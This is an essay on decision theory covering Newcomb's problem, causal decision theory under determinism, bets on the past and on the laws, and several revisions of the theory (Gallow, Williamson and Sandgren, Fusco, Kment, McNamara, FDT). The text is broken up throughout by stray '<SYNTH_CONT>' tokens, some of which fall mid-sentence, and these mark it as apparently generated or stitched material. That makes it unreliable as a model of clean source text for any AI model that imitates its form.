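| Bet 1 | Win $3 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $3 |

Bet 1 is $2 better in both columns, so CDT still recommends it. But people who take it lose 20 cents on average, while those who take Bet 2 gain 20 cents. Neither state now rules out either bet, so the reply about freedom no longer applies. However, the change also weakens Ahmed's argument, because the case is now an ordinary Newcomb problem with an unreliable predictor and raises no new objection to two-boxers who take Bet 1.

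### What exactly is the bet on?

The bet on the past is also a weaker objection to CDT when we spell out the proposition. As first stated, P implies that you take Bet 2, so you can make P false by taking Bet 1. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, Schwarz points out that P is then within your control, and that you should take Bet 2 according to CDT too.

Ahmed's paper gives a more exact version, in which you raise your hand to take Bet 1 and lower it to take Bet 2. P is now the proposition that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the laws of the actual world, determines that you lower your hand. In any imagined world, whether P is true depends only on how things were on that date.

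Schwarz thinks the word "actual" still causes trouble, and illustrates this with a bet on the proposition that everything is just as it actually is. The bet pays $1 if the proposition is true and costs $10 if it is false. Betting against it pays $10 if it is false and costs $1 if it is true. The proposition sounds trivially true, so you plan to bet on it. But if you had bet against it, your bet would have been different from how it actually is, and you would apparently have won $10. CDT therefore seems to tell you to bet against a triviality. The sentence "everything is just as it actually is" can express either a triviality that holds in every world or the very specific claim that the world is exactly like this one. We use the first reading to judge the bet, then switch to the second to work out what would have happened if you had bet against it. Schwarz suspects that people make the same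 switch when they hear about "the actual laws" in P.

Someone also has to settle the bet. A bookmaker can't inspect the world of 10 million BC, so he would presumably look at your hand. Your winnings would then depend on your hand and not on the past, so CDT would tell you to lower it. Ahmed saw this problem and suggested leaving out the bookmaker. You then just have a strong wish that the ancient world was in a state that leads to your lowering your hand, and a mild wish to raise it. Schwarz has no strong intuition about this case, but leans towards raising the hand. To him, the ancient state looks like a prediction that has already been made.

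Without the bookmaker, you also have to care a great deal about an ancient arrangement of particles for its own sake. Lavinia had staked her career on a claim of this kind, and Dorr was untroubled by odd results about her because her priorities were so strange. A defender of his view can discount our judgements about the revised bet for the same reason. Gallow's past case also raises a doubt about how you could be certain of c. Suppose you coin a word for whatever the early universe was like and become certain that the universe fits it. Dorr notes that if history had been different, the word would have stood for something else, and your belief would still have been true. To be certain of c in the way that causes trouble, you would have to know the details of what the early universe was like.

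Dorr doesn't extend these doubts to the laws. A physicist can believe a simple deterministic theory and want to tell the truth about it without having strange desires. Dorr finds it absurd that she should have to deny the theory, and uses Ahmed's case to argue for keeping the laws fixed. Ahmed had called it unmotivated to combine CDT with counterfactuals that keep the laws fixed, since this gives up the principle that you should ignore whatever your choice doesn't affect. Dorr replies that no theory can fully satisfy that principle under determinism, because on Lewis's account your choice affects neither the past nor the laws, and you can't hold both fixed.

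## How has causal decision theory been revised to handle those bets?

Dorr's reply assumes that, under determinism, you can't hold both the past and the laws fixed while you imagine a different choice. Several philosophers have revised CDT to avoid this problem, either by holding both fixed anyway or by changing which imagined outcomes count. We can ask two questions about each revision. Does someone who follows it take the sensible side of the bets, affirming a deterministic theory she believes and taking Bet 2 in Ahmed's bet on the past? And does she still take both boxes when the predictor has read a brain state that settles her choice, as the scanner does with the toy machine? With Lewis's counterfactuals, a follower of orthodox CDT gets both bets wrong and takes both boxes.

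### Gallow's separate models

Gallow thinks both can stay fixed. He expands Dorr's puzzle about the extra blink into four claims about a deterministic world in which you chose option a:

1. If you hadn't chosen a, nothing would have broken a law.
2. If you hadn't chosen a, the initial conditions of the universe would have been the same.
3. If you hadn't chosen a, at least one thing that is actually true would have been false.
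4. If two things would each have been true, then whatever follows from them together would also have been true.

Under determinism, claims 1, 2 and 4 imply that everything actually true would still have been true if you hadn't chosen a, which contradicts claim 3. Lewis rejects claim 1 and Dorr rejects claim 2. Rejecting claim 3 would be worse, because then nothing would depend on your choice and all your options would always have the same value. Gallow rejects claim 4. In a letter to Jonathan Bennett, Lewis had once sketched a view that also rejects claim 4, but he didn't endorse it.

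Gallow's account of when a causal counterfactual is true shows how claim 4 could fail. Schwarz summarises the account in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. It uses causal models like the one for the firing squad. The variables in a correct model must be distinct, meaning that every combination of their values is possible. A counterfactual is true if there is some correct model in which an intervention that makes the antecedent true also makes the consequent true. Different counterfactuals can rely on different models.

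Let B be 1 if you choose differently and 0 if you choose as you actually do. Let M be 1 if something breaks a law, and let C be 1 if the initial conditions are the actual ones. In a model with only B and M, there is no arrow between them, so M stays at 0 when you set B to 1. In a model with only B and C, C stays at 1. But no correct model contains all three variables, because if M is 0 and C is 1, determinism guarantees that B is 0. So Gallow's semantics implies that if you had chosen differently, the laws would have held, and it also implies that the initial conditions would have been the same, but it never implies that both would have been true together.

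This is enough to handle Gallow's own two bets. In "Betting on a miracle", there would have been no miracle whichever bet you took, so you should take bet a and win $10. In "Betting on the past", the initial conditions would have been c whichever bet you took, so you should again take bet a.

Gallow also avoids Elga's proof, which assumed that supposing a choice leaves you with ordinary probabilities. On Gallow's view, you could be nearly certain that D would be true if you kept your hand down, and also nearly certain that H would be true if you did. Ordinary probabilities don't allow this, because H and D can't both be true if your hand is down.

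Ahmed's bet on the past is different because the bettor doesn't know whether P is true, though she knows that her choice has no causal influence on it. On Gallow's semantics, P would therefore have had the same truth value whichever bet she took, so Bet 1 is $9 better. She takes it and loses a dollar. By the same reasoning, she takes both boxes even when the scanner reads everything that settles her choice.

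### Schwarz's objections

One of Schwarz's eleven objections concerns the claim that miracles don't depend on your choice. On Lewis's ranking, the closest worlds where you choose differently all contain a miracle, which suggests that M does depend on B. Gallow replies that dependence also requires that the closest worlds where you make your actual choice contain no miracles, and some of them do. Schwarz finds this puzzling, because the actual world contains no miracle and is surely more similar to itself than any other world is. In the comments on the post, Gallow answers that you could have made the same choice in slightly different ways, and these ways matter too.

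Another objection is that the problem returns if the laws are described more vaguely. Suppose the deterministic laws contain a constant that could be 0 or 1 and is actually 1. You decline to bet that a certain past event never happened, because you are sure it did. If the constant had been 0, the same initial conditions would have led to a history without the event, and you would have taken the bet.

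Suppose a model includes the initial conditions, your choice, your winnings, and whether exceptionless laws of this general form hold. Because the model leaves the value of the constant open, any choice is compatible with any initial conditions, whether or not such laws hold. If we hold the initial conditions and the form of the laws fixed, and suppose that you bet, the constant must have been 0. So Gallow's semantics seems to imply that if you had bet that the event never happened, it never would have happened.

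Gallow says he could accept a requirement that variables be suitably natural, which might exclude the model. But Schwarz already doubts that M, which describes whether any law is broken anywhere, belongs in a causal model. A requirement strict enough to exclude the general form of the laws might exclude M too.

The objection that matters most for decisions concerns bets on both facts at once. Suppose you are confident that nothing ever breaks a law and that the initial conditions were c. You are offered a bet that wins $1 if nothing breaks a law and loses $1 if something does, and a similar bet on the initial conditions. Gallow's theory recommends both bets. But if a single bet depends on the two facts together, no correct model contains all the variables, and it is unclear what you should do. Schwarz asks how you could be required to accept two bets separately but not an equivalent single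 bet. Gallow could evaluate the two payments separately and add the results, but this works only if the value of one payment doesn't depend on whether you also get the other.

### Worlds that couldn't exist

In *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory*, Williamson and Sandgren (2021) also try to make the laws independent of your choice. In their version of the choice between affirming and denying L, a scientist is finishing a paper. She is 95% confident of L, and being right is worth 1. If her dependency hypotheses are simply "L is true" and "L is false", affirming L is worth 0.95 and denying it 0.05, so Lewis's formula gives the sensible answer. The formula goes wrong only when we spell out the dependency hypotheses with his counterfactuals, which imply that L would have been false if she had chosen differently.

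One of Williamson and Sandgren's solutions is to allow impossible worlds into the semantics, an idea they take from the philosopher Daniel Nolan, who had independent reasons for it. If you had dropped a cup, it might have broken, but it sounds wrong to say that the laws of physics or the early universe would have been different. In an impossible world, you can drop the cup even though the past and the laws are exactly as they are here. Williamson and Sandgren count such a world as closer to ours than any possible world where you drop it. On this view, the robot Chell can imagine making a different choice with the same past and the same laws, without making a mistake.

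The contradiction has to stay small, because in a world where every statement is true, you would both win and lose every bet. Williamson and Sandgren therefore treat worlds with fewer impossible facts as closer, other things being equal. Nolan's example of a minor impossibility is a world just like ours except that the philosopher Hobbes secretly squared the circle. Likewise, the closest world where the scientist denies L contains one impossibility, at about the time of her choice, and everything then continues normally. L is still true there, so she is wrong to deny it. Schwarz had suggested something similar in *Decision-making under determinism*, but wondered how to value a contradictory outcome. Williamson and Sandgren answer that the value depends on what happens to you in that world, such as whether you win.

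They prefer this to Dorr's approach because letting the past vary can give the scientist reason to deny a claim about the past despite her strong evidence for it, as in Gallow's "Betting on the past".

### Betting on the actual laws

Their alternative solution uses only possible worlds and reinterprets the bet. Physicists who disagree about L care whether L is true in this world, not whether it would be true in a world where they had said something else. Let L@ be the proposition that the actual world obeys L, where "the actual world" is a rigid designator, an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible world we discuss. Suppose L is true. If the scientist had denied it, a miracle would have made L false in the imagined world. But L@ would still have been true, because it is about our world, so she would have lost the bet.

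Williamson and Sandgren accept an odd consequence of this. In the imagined world, the scientist says that the actual laws are not L, and she loses even though she is right about the world she lives in.

A critic can also stipulate that the bet is on L and not on L@. Williamson and Sandgren reply that this version isn't a coherent decision, because they require dependency hypotheses to remain true whatever you do, and here they don't. That requirement could be used to dismiss many awkward cases, so it would be better not to need it. The impossible-worlds solution doesn't need it, because if the laws stay the same in the closest impossible worlds, betting on L is equivalent to betting on L@.

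Neither solution helps with Ahmed's bet on the past, because once P is independent of your choice, Bet 1 dominates Bet 2. The problem with the bet on the laws can also return. Suppose a physicist friend tells the scientist that if L is true, it determines that she won't affirm it. She is as confident of L as before, so by the same calculation she should affirm it, even though L must be false if she does.

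The word "actual" creates a further problem. Suppose a bet costs you $10 if you actually take it and pays you $100 if you actually don't take it. You get nothing if you turn it down. If b is your credence that you will take the bet, then

U(take the bet) = −10b + 100(1 − b) = 100 − 110b

According to CDT, you should take the bet if b is less than 10/11, although everyone who takes it loses $10. Williamson and Sandgren regard all these cases as counterexamples to standard CDT. Someone who adopts either of their solutions and changes nothing else will also take both boxes when the scan settles her choice, since her choice doesn't change the brain state or the contents of the box.

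### Fusco's answer to Elga

In *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, Fusco (2023) accepts Elga's algebra but disputes what it shows about CDT. Elga's proof uses one set of credences to value the options in both problems. But credences can change as you deliberate. Fusco argues that different prizes can change them in different directions, so that by the time you act you have different credences in the two problems.

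In her example, you live in Hoboken, New Jersey, and can stay there or take a free bus to Secaucus. A predictor left $10 in Hoboken if she expected you to stay, and $15 in Secaucus if she expected you to go. You trust her completely, and you start out 75% confident that you will stay.

U(stay) = 0.75 × 10 = 7.50

U(go) = 0.25 × 15 = 3.75

Staying looks better, so on Skyrms's account of deliberation you become more confident that you will stay, which makes staying look better still. You end up sure that you will stay.

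Suppose instead that a predictor put $20 in your bank account if she expected you to stay, and that $5 is waiting in Secaucus whatever she expected. This is a small Newcomb problem. Going is $5 better whatever you expect, so you become sure that you will go. You start both deliberations with the same credences but end with different ones. Fusco says that you could likewise raise your hand to endorse D in Elga's first problem and keep it down in his Newcomb problem.

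Fusco says that if you face both of Elga's problems at once, you have a new problem in which the payoffs are added together. Suppose keeping your hand down earns you $1,000 and being right about D earns you $2,000. Neither option then dominates, so a causal decision theorist can raise her hand without giving up her commitment to two-boxing. Fusco also departs from Skyrms by letting you choose any option that still looks at least as good as the others once you are sure you will take it, even if your initial credences favoured something else.

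This blocks the step from Elga's proof to the failure of CDT, but it doesn't explain why you should endorse D. On Lewis's counterfactuals, denying a deterministic theory looked better whichever answer you expected to give, so changing your expectations couldn't make affirming it look better. Fusco also needs the theory to remain probable when you suppose that you give the other answer. She takes no position on whether the past or the laws would have been different if you had chosen otherwise, and says that what to do doesn't seem to depend on this. That is plausible in New Jersey, where the payoffs depend only on predictions, but less so when you are betting on the laws themselves.

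Fusco's treatment of the Newcomb problem is clearer. You keep your hand down even though H concerns the past state that would settle whether you raise it. By the same reasoning, you take both boxes when the scan settles your choice. Bet 1 also dominates Bet 2, so you take Bet 1 and lose a dollar in Ahmed's bet on the past.

### Crossing out outcomes that break a law

Sandgren and Williamson (2020), in *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision*, had already proposed a theory that recommends Bet 2. They think that a counterfactual can be true and still be irrelevant to what you should do. Their example is Simone, who is certain of determinism. She can win a car worth $10,000 if H, a proposition about the past, is true, but she loses $10 if it is false. She is 99% confident of H, and she knows that H and the laws together determine that she won't bet. If she treats H as independent of her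 choice,

U(bet) = 0.99 × 10,000 − 0.01 × 10 = 9,899.90

But under the actual laws, she can bet only if H is false. Perhaps she would have won the car if she had bet, but only in a world with different laws. Sandgren and Williamson call it wishful to bet because of that possibility. They leave open whether she is able to bet, but say that even if she is, she should give no weight to winning the car.

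Their Selective Causal Decision Theory adds two steps before CDT's usual calculation. You begin by crossing out every combination of an act and a state that you know would break a law. Then, for each act, you set aside the states in which you crossed it out and rescale your credences in the remaining states so that they add up to 1. After that, you calculate expected utility as before:

Uₛ(A) = Σₖ Pr(K | K doesn't rule out A) × D(K & A)

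In Ahmed's bet on the past, P rules out Bet 1 if it is true and Bet 2 if it is false, so you evaluate Bet 1 only where P is false and Bet 2 only where P is true.

Uₛ(Bet 1) = −1

Uₛ(Bet 2) = 1

Ordinary CDT can leave a state out of the calculation only if your credence in it is 0, and then the state is left out for every act. Selective CDT can leave P out when evaluating one bet and include it when evaluating the other.

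Sandgren and Williamson also use the theory against the reply that such cases aren't genuine decisions. Consider three states, each of which rules out one of your three options:

| | P rules out option 1 | Q rules out option 2 | R rules out option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| Option 2 | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Option 3 | $10 | $10 | $0 |

Two options remain open in every state, so you have a real choice. But if you are confident enough of P, CDT recommends option 1, which pays only in the state that rules it out. Under Selective CDT, option 1 is worth nothing and the other two are worth $10 each. Someone who accepts Selective CDT's advice here has little reason to refuse all advice about Ahmed's bet just because each state there leaves only one option open.

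### Does this leave two-boxing intact?

Sandgren and Williamson say that Selective CDT recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, and this is true for an ordinary reliable predictor. As far as you know, taking one box and finding it empty would break no law of nature, so you exclude no possibilities.

They don't discuss a scanner that reads everything that settles your choice, but we can apply their steps to the toy machine. The machine is certain of its rule and of how the scanner works, so it knows that one-boxing with an empty box and two-boxing with a full box would each break a law. It crosses out both combinations, which leaves $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. Under selective CDT, the machine should therefore one-box, as the critic of CDT also recommends.

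When every state leaves exactly one act open, "K doesn't rule out A" and "you will do A" are equivalent for someone who is certain of the laws, so the rescaled credences are EDT's conditional probabilities. Sandgren and Williamson deny that their theory is evidential, because you cross out an outcome for breaking the laws, not because your act would be evidence against it. This difference in motivation is real, and it has practical consequences when states leave several acts open, but it has none for the toy machine.

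They also leave open how sure you must be that an outcome would break a law. Suppose you are 99% confident that P determines that you take Bet 2, and 99% confident that its falsity determines that you take Bet 1. If you may cross out an outcome only when you are certain that it would break a law, you should take Bet 1. If high confidence is enough, you should take Bet 2, but we then need to know how high. The rule could instead let you cross out any outcome you know would break a law, even if you aren't certain that it would.

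The strict version brings back the jump at perfection. Two-boxing is $1,000 better if you are 99.9999% confident that the scan settles your choice, but one-boxing is $999,000 better if you are certain. Sandgren and Williamson reply that a tiny loss of certainty can mark the difference between an impossible outcome and an unlikely one. This explains why someone might draw the line there, but not why so much money should depend on it. They suggest that a lower threshold might be vague, so that if you are 98% confident that two-boxing with a full box would break a law, there may be no fact about whether you should two-box.

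Toby Solomon takes a different approach to these cases in *Causal Decision Theory's Predetermination Problem* (2021). According to Williamson and Sandgren, he thinks we must reject the possibility of determinism, at least while we are deliberating. The toy machine would then have to set aside its own rule, and could two-box for the usual reason. But it is hard to see how this helps a physicist who has to say whether a deterministic theory is true, because she would have to reject the theory to decide what to say about it.

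### Kment and degrees of belief in determinism

Kment's theory is much like Selective CDT, but it gives some weight to even a small suspicion of determinism. He thinks you should evaluate each option assuming that the facts your decision doesn't affect allow it. If you are certain that those facts leave all your options open, this assumption adds no information, and you should follow CDT. If you are certain that they settle your choice, assuming that they allow an option amounts to assuming that you take it, so you should follow EDT.

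An example with made-up numbers shows what happens in between. Let d be your credence that you are like the toy machine, so that your brain state settles your choice and the scanner reads that state perfectly. In that case, you are equally likely to have either kind of brain state. Otherwise, nothing settles your choice, and the box has a probability of one half of being full whichever option you take.

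If we assume that the unaffected facts allow one-boxing, we exclude only the case in which your brain state settles that you two-box. If we assume that they allow two-boxing, we exclude the case in which it settles that you one-box. Treating these assumptions as ordinary conditional probabilities,

Pr(full | one-boxing is allowed) = 1/(2 − d)

Pr(full | two-boxing is allowed) = (1 − d)/(2 − d)

| Credence that your choice is settled (d) | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
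|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.1 | $526,316 | $474,684 |
| 0.5 | $666,667 | $334,333 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

One-boxing becomes better once d reaches just under 0.2%. So anyone who takes determinism at all seriously and thinks the scanner might read whatever settles her choice should take one box.

Selective CDT needn't agree, because a dependency hypothesis describes only how the outcomes depend on your acts. "The box is full whatever you do" can be true whether or not your brain state settles your choice. On the strict version, you can't exclude the combination of two-boxing and a full box if you give any credence to the possibility that your brain state doesn't settle your choice.

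Kment has to give up the principle that you should take an option if it does better than the alternative however the facts unaffected by your choice turn out. Two-boxing in Newcomb's problem and Bet 1 in Ahmed's bet on the past both meet that condition, but Kment recommends one-boxing and Bet 2 when you are certain that unaffected facts settle your choice. He recommends two-boxing, as orthodox CDT does, only when you are confident enough that those facts don't settle it.

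His theory still treats a settled choice very differently from an almost settled one. If you are certain that a random event in your brain has even a one-in-a-million chance of reversing your choice, the facts your choice doesn't affect allow both options, so it seems you should two-box. The values of the options change gradually as you become more confident in determinism, but not as you come to think the world is closer to deterministic.

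### Letting context decide what stays fixed

McNamara tries to keep two-boxing while recommending the sensible bets. He thinks causal decision theorists have paid too little attention to how much the meaning of a counterfactual depends on context. Even when we aren't backtracking, we don't always hold the same things fixed.

In a well-known example from Sidney Morgenbesser, you decline a bet on heads while a coin is in the air, and the coin lands heads. It seems true that if you had accepted, you would have won, although this holds fixed how the coin landed, which happened after your choice. It doesn't seem true that you would have won if someone had flipped a different coin. McNamara's explanation is that whether you accept the bet has no causal influence on how the coin lands, but the choice of coin does.

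On his view, the context raises a question, such as "How did the coin land?", and its answer must be the same in the closest world as in the actual world. Every possible answer must be compatible with the choice we are imagining, and none may depend causally on it. When you make a decision, the question is roughly how the outcomes you care about depend causally on what you do.

In the bet on the laws, the natural question is whether L is true. If you hold the answer fixed and are confident of L, you should bet on it. In Newcomb's problem, the natural question is how much money is in the opaque box, and if you hold that fixed, you should take both boxes. Unlike Lewis's dependency hypotheses, McNamara's questions needn't cover everything outside your influence. Brian Hedden had pointed out that if a hypothesis includes all the laws and the whole past, it may rule out some of your options, and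 then we can't assign those options a value.

The bet on the past raises more than one question. If the question is whether P is true, Bet 1 dominates. But suppose P concerns only the ancient state of the world, and L says that certain deterministic laws hold. You are nearly certain of L, and you know that under L you take Bet 2 if P is true and Bet 1 if it is false. You can then describe the same bets like this:

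| | L is true | L is false, P is true | L is false, P is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Lose $1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Each state is compatible with both bets, and none depends causally on which bet you take. Given these states, you should take Bet 2. We can't decide between the bets by asking whether P and L are both true, because if they are, you can't take Bet 1.

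McNamara treats the context as indeterminate rather than simply picking the table that gives the answer he wants. He then looks for the most detailed question that an answer to either of the competing questions would settle. No informative question does this here, because L could be true whether or not P is, and learning that one is true wouldn't tell you whether the other is. As a result, neither the past nor the laws are automatically fixed. McNamara says that his theory gives the right answers in both of Ahmed's cases.

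The requirements on questions are principled, since McNamara defends them with examples like the coin, which have nothing to do with Ahmed's bets. It is less clear that they can separate the bet on the past from a brain scan that settles your choice. We can describe that case in a similar way:

| | The scanner reads everything that settles your choice | It doesn't, and the box is full | It doesn't, and the box is empty |
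|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Your choice doesn't causally influence the laws, how your brain works or what the scanner reads, and each state is compatible with both options. So the question behind this table seems to meet McNamara's requirements just as well as the question about the box's contents. If you are nearly certain of the first state, this table favours one-boxing.

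McNamara thinks Newcomb's problem differs in important ways from the bet on the past. With an ordinary predictor, he can point out that the prediction's accuracy depends causally on your choice, so we can't hold it fixed. But he can't say this about the laws or the scanner's range. To defend two-boxing in this case, he would need another reason to treat what the box contains as the only relevant question.

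### How the revisions compare

The theories that clearly recommend Bet 2 also recommend one-boxing after a scan that settles your choice, as expected, since Ahmed's bet on the past has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with such a scan. Of the theories here, only McNamara's might treat the two cases differently, and only if the context raises different questions in each. In the table, the combined theory is Selective CDT with either of Williamson and Sandgren's ways of keeping the laws fixed. Williamson and Sandgren propose this combination to handle both kinds of bet.

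| Theory | Sensible bet on the laws? | Bet 2 in Ahmed's bet on the past? | Both boxes when the scan settles your choice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals | No | No | Yes |
| Gallow | Yes | No | Yes |
| Impossible worlds or "actual" laws, without Selective CDT | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fusco | Yes, if supposing the other choice leaves the laws probable | No | Yes |
| Selective CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals | No | Yes | No |
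| The combined theory | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kment | Yes | Yes | No |
| McNamara | Yes | Yes | Depends on which question the context raises |

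## How do decision theories work that make the past fit the choice?

Kment and the defenders of Selective CDT recommend one-boxing only when something outside your influence settles your choice. Other theories recommend one-boxing against most good predictors, because they let the prediction vary with the choice you imagine. They differ in what else they let vary.

### Three places to intervene

Anna Salamon compares some of these theories in her LessWrong post *Decision theory*, using Judea Pearl's causal graphs. She asks which variable you should intervene on to represent your choice. It could be your act, your inner workings (the physical circuitry between what you sense and what you do), or the output of the computation that circuitry carries out.

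Suppose the toy machine's switch is at 0, so the opaque box is empty and the machine will take both boxes. The machine's inner workings are just the switch. Let F be the answer its decision procedure gives. A procedure can run in more than one place, as when two calculators work out the same sum. Assume for now that the predictor looks at the switch and works out F too.

| What you set | Switch at nine | One-boxing pays | Two-boxing pays |
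|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Stays at 0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| The inner workings | Matches the choice | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |
| The procedure's answer, F | Stays at 0, unless it depends on F | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

If you set the act, you are following CDT and should take both boxes. Setting either of the other two favours one-boxing.

The second row depends on when you set the switch. If you set it at nine, before the scan, the scanner reads the new position. If you set it at half past nine, after the scan, the contents of the box stay the same and two-boxing is again $1,000 better. So an agent who intervenes on her inner workings one-boxes only if she treats herself as choosing what her brain was like before the scan.

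In the third row, the prediction fits the choice, but the past brain state may not. Setting F changes only what depends on F. If the switch doesn't depend on F, you have to imagine a machine that one-boxes with its switch at 0, and a predictor who read the 0 and correctly expected the machine to one-box. A reader of Salamon's post suggested drawing an arrow from the algorithm to the inner workings and another from the inner workings to the act, so that setting F would change the switch too.

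The second and third interventions also lead to different choices when nobody scans you. Salamon describes a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The other player, Clippy, can't scan your brain but may be running your algorithm. If you intervene on your inner workings, you should defect, because they have no physical influence on Clippy. If you intervene on the algorithm's output and think Clippy is likely enough to share the algorithm, you should cooperate.

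### Choosing between whole histories

In evidential decision theory (EDT), you compare your options using ordinary conditional probabilities, with no need for an intervention. The probabilities you assign to past events vary with the option you're considering, to the extent that your evidence connects those events to your choice.

Ahmed pictures this as a choice between whole histories that were separate all along, whereas a causal decision theorist imagines one history that splits into a branch for each option at the moment of choice. In Ahmed's picture, the toy machine has two complete histories that obey its rule, and they don't share a past that splits at ten o'clock. By deciding to one-box, the machine finds out that it has been in the history with the full box from the start.

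The picture suits determinism, since two lawful histories with different choices must differ all the way back. But EDT lets everything that your choice is evidence about vary, whether or not a predictor is involved, and this can lead to odd advice. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example called XOR Blackmail. You have heard a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and perfect predictor finds out whether it does, and sends you a letter if exactly one of these is true:

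1. You have no termites, and you will pay the predictor $1,000 on receiving the letter.
2. You have termites, and you won't pay.

Once the letter arrives, you can be sure that you have termites if you refuse to pay and that you don't if you pay. Under EDT you should therefore pay, although paying has no effect on the termites. The tickle defence doesn't change this, because under EDT you should pay even if you know your own mind perfectly. An evidentialist can accept that you should pay, since people who get the letter and pay do end up $999,000 better off than people who get it and refuse. But someone who one-boxes because the prediction follows from how she decides has no such reason to pay.

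### Setting the output

FDT lets the prediction vary but not the termites. If V is the value of the outcome and "do" marks an intervention, the formulas for the two theories differ in one place:

CDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(Act = a))

FDT: choose the a that maximises E(V | do(F = a))

For the toy machine, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Draw a graph with a node for F, and arrows from F to the machine's act and to the prediction. Another arrow goes from the prediction to the contents of the box.
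2. Set F to "one box" and follow the arrows. The predictor expects one-boxing and fills the box, the machine takes only that box, and the payoff is $1,000,000.
3. Set F to "both boxes" and follow them again. The predictor leaves the box empty, the machine takes both, and the payoff is $1,000.
4. Output the answer with the higher payoff, which is "one box".

With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff is $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, as under EDT. In the termite case, no arrow runs from F to the termites, so you should refuse to pay.

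Yudkowsky and Soares argue that someone who follows FDT has no reason to change her mind at the end and take the other $1,000 as well, even though she knows that she one-boxes and is therefore 99% sure that the box is full. To imagine two-boxing, they say, she has to imagine her procedure giving a different answer, and then the box would probably be empty. They compare CDT's way of imagining the choice to asking what would happen if a working calculator showed 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum was still 7336.

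### Does a brain scan share the computation?

The toy machine's original scanner only read the switch and didn't work anything out. It is unclear whether such a reading depends on F or is only a sign of what F will be.

Yudkowsky and Soares assume the predictor builds a representation of the agent, which could be a mental model, notes on scratch paper or a computer simulation. By contrast, the lesion in the smoking case doesn't represent anyone's reasoning, so under FDT you may smoke. A comment on Salamon's post describes a predictor more like the lesion. It only checks whether you have a red or a blue dot on your forehead. A red dot has always gone with a mental dysfunction that makes people answer "one box" to every question, and a blue dot with a working brain. The commenter thinks all the theories in the post would recommend two-boxing here, and suspects that many two-boxers have this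 kind of predictor in mind.

A prediction based on a brain scan may or may not depend on F. It does if the predictor uses the scan to model how your brain will reason about the boxes. Suppose instead that the predictor looks up your neural pattern in a table and fills the box if most people with that pattern have one-boxed. If those people reasoned as you do, their choices were also outputs of F, so the table's entries depend on F. Otherwise, nobody has worked out your answer, so setting F seems to leave the box's contents unchanged, and you should take both boxes.

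Soares has since written that a predictor doesn't need to reproduce a whole person. Someone who couldn't foresee what you would draw on a blank page might easily work out whether you would one-box. He thinks a predictor shares your algorithm if it reasons accurately about this one decision.

That helps with some scans, but it isn't a general test. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has a comparable method for the non-causal arrows that FDT needs. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. An agent who intervenes on her inner workings can handle the brain-reader more easily, because she only needs to know that the scanner physically read her brain.

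### The software twins

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a case in which two machines clearly run the same computation. You are a deterministic AI system that wants money only for itself. Someone copies you perfectly, puts the copy far away and gives you both identical inputs. Each of you can send the other $1,000,000 or take $1,000 for yourself.

Your choice has no causal effect on your copy's, so under CDT you should take the $1,000. If you are 99% sure that your copy will take the $1,000 too, then under CDT taking it is worth $11,000 and sending the million is worth $10,000. Carlsmith objects that if you send the million, you should expect to get $1,000,000, not $10,000, because your copy will send it too.

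Carlsmith imagines that you and your copy each have a whiteboard. Whatever you write on yours appears on your copy's, because your copy writes it too. If someone offered you ten million dollars to make the two boards differ, you would fail. He concludes that you have a kind of control over things you don't cause, including some facts about the past. If someone locked away a copy of you on Monday and later ran it with Friday's inputs, it would do what you did on Friday. You can't change what Monday's copy does with those inputs, but he thinks you still decide it.

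This is probably the most persuasive case for letting the other choice vary with yours. No predictor is rewarding people for being irrational, and nobody has to interpret a scan. A causal decision theorist also can't recommend sending the million on the grounds that you might be the copy, as she could when the predictor ran a simulation, because sending the money costs you $1,000 and causes you no gain whichever of the two you are.

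Soares thinks the case seems magical only because we take "you" to refer to one of the two machines. If the same program is running in both places, he says, "you" refers to both. He thinks the algorithm they share controls both machines, so neither machine controls the other. People rarely have exact copies, but he thinks two people can share the small part of their reasoning that settles a simple decision.

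A two-boxer can still say that your copy's choice is causally independent of yours and that, whatever it does, you are $1,000 richer if you take the money. To be consistent, a two-boxer should say this, since Lewis had argued that a prisoner's dilemma between two people who think alike is a Newcomb problem. The twin case makes this position harder to believe but adds no new argument against it.

### Supposing that a function gives a different answer

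Yudkowsky and Soares accused CDT of relying on impossible interventions, but their own theory relies on them too. To evaluate an answer you don't give, you have to suppose that the same function returns a different output for the same input. As Leong objected, this is impossible in a stricter sense than breaking a law of nature.

Barnett, in *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, explains why this might be fatal to FDT. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction. If you suppose that F is "both boxes" when it is really "one box", you can prove that two-boxing pays $1,000 and also that it pays $10 million, so FDT could recommend anything.

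Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions, but regard the difficulty as technical rather than philosophical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, even though that supposition may turn out to be contradictory. You also don't need everything that follows logically to apply FDT's formula. You only follow the arrows from F, and none leads to ten million dollars. This blocks the proof, but whoever draws the arrows has already decided which consequences to include.

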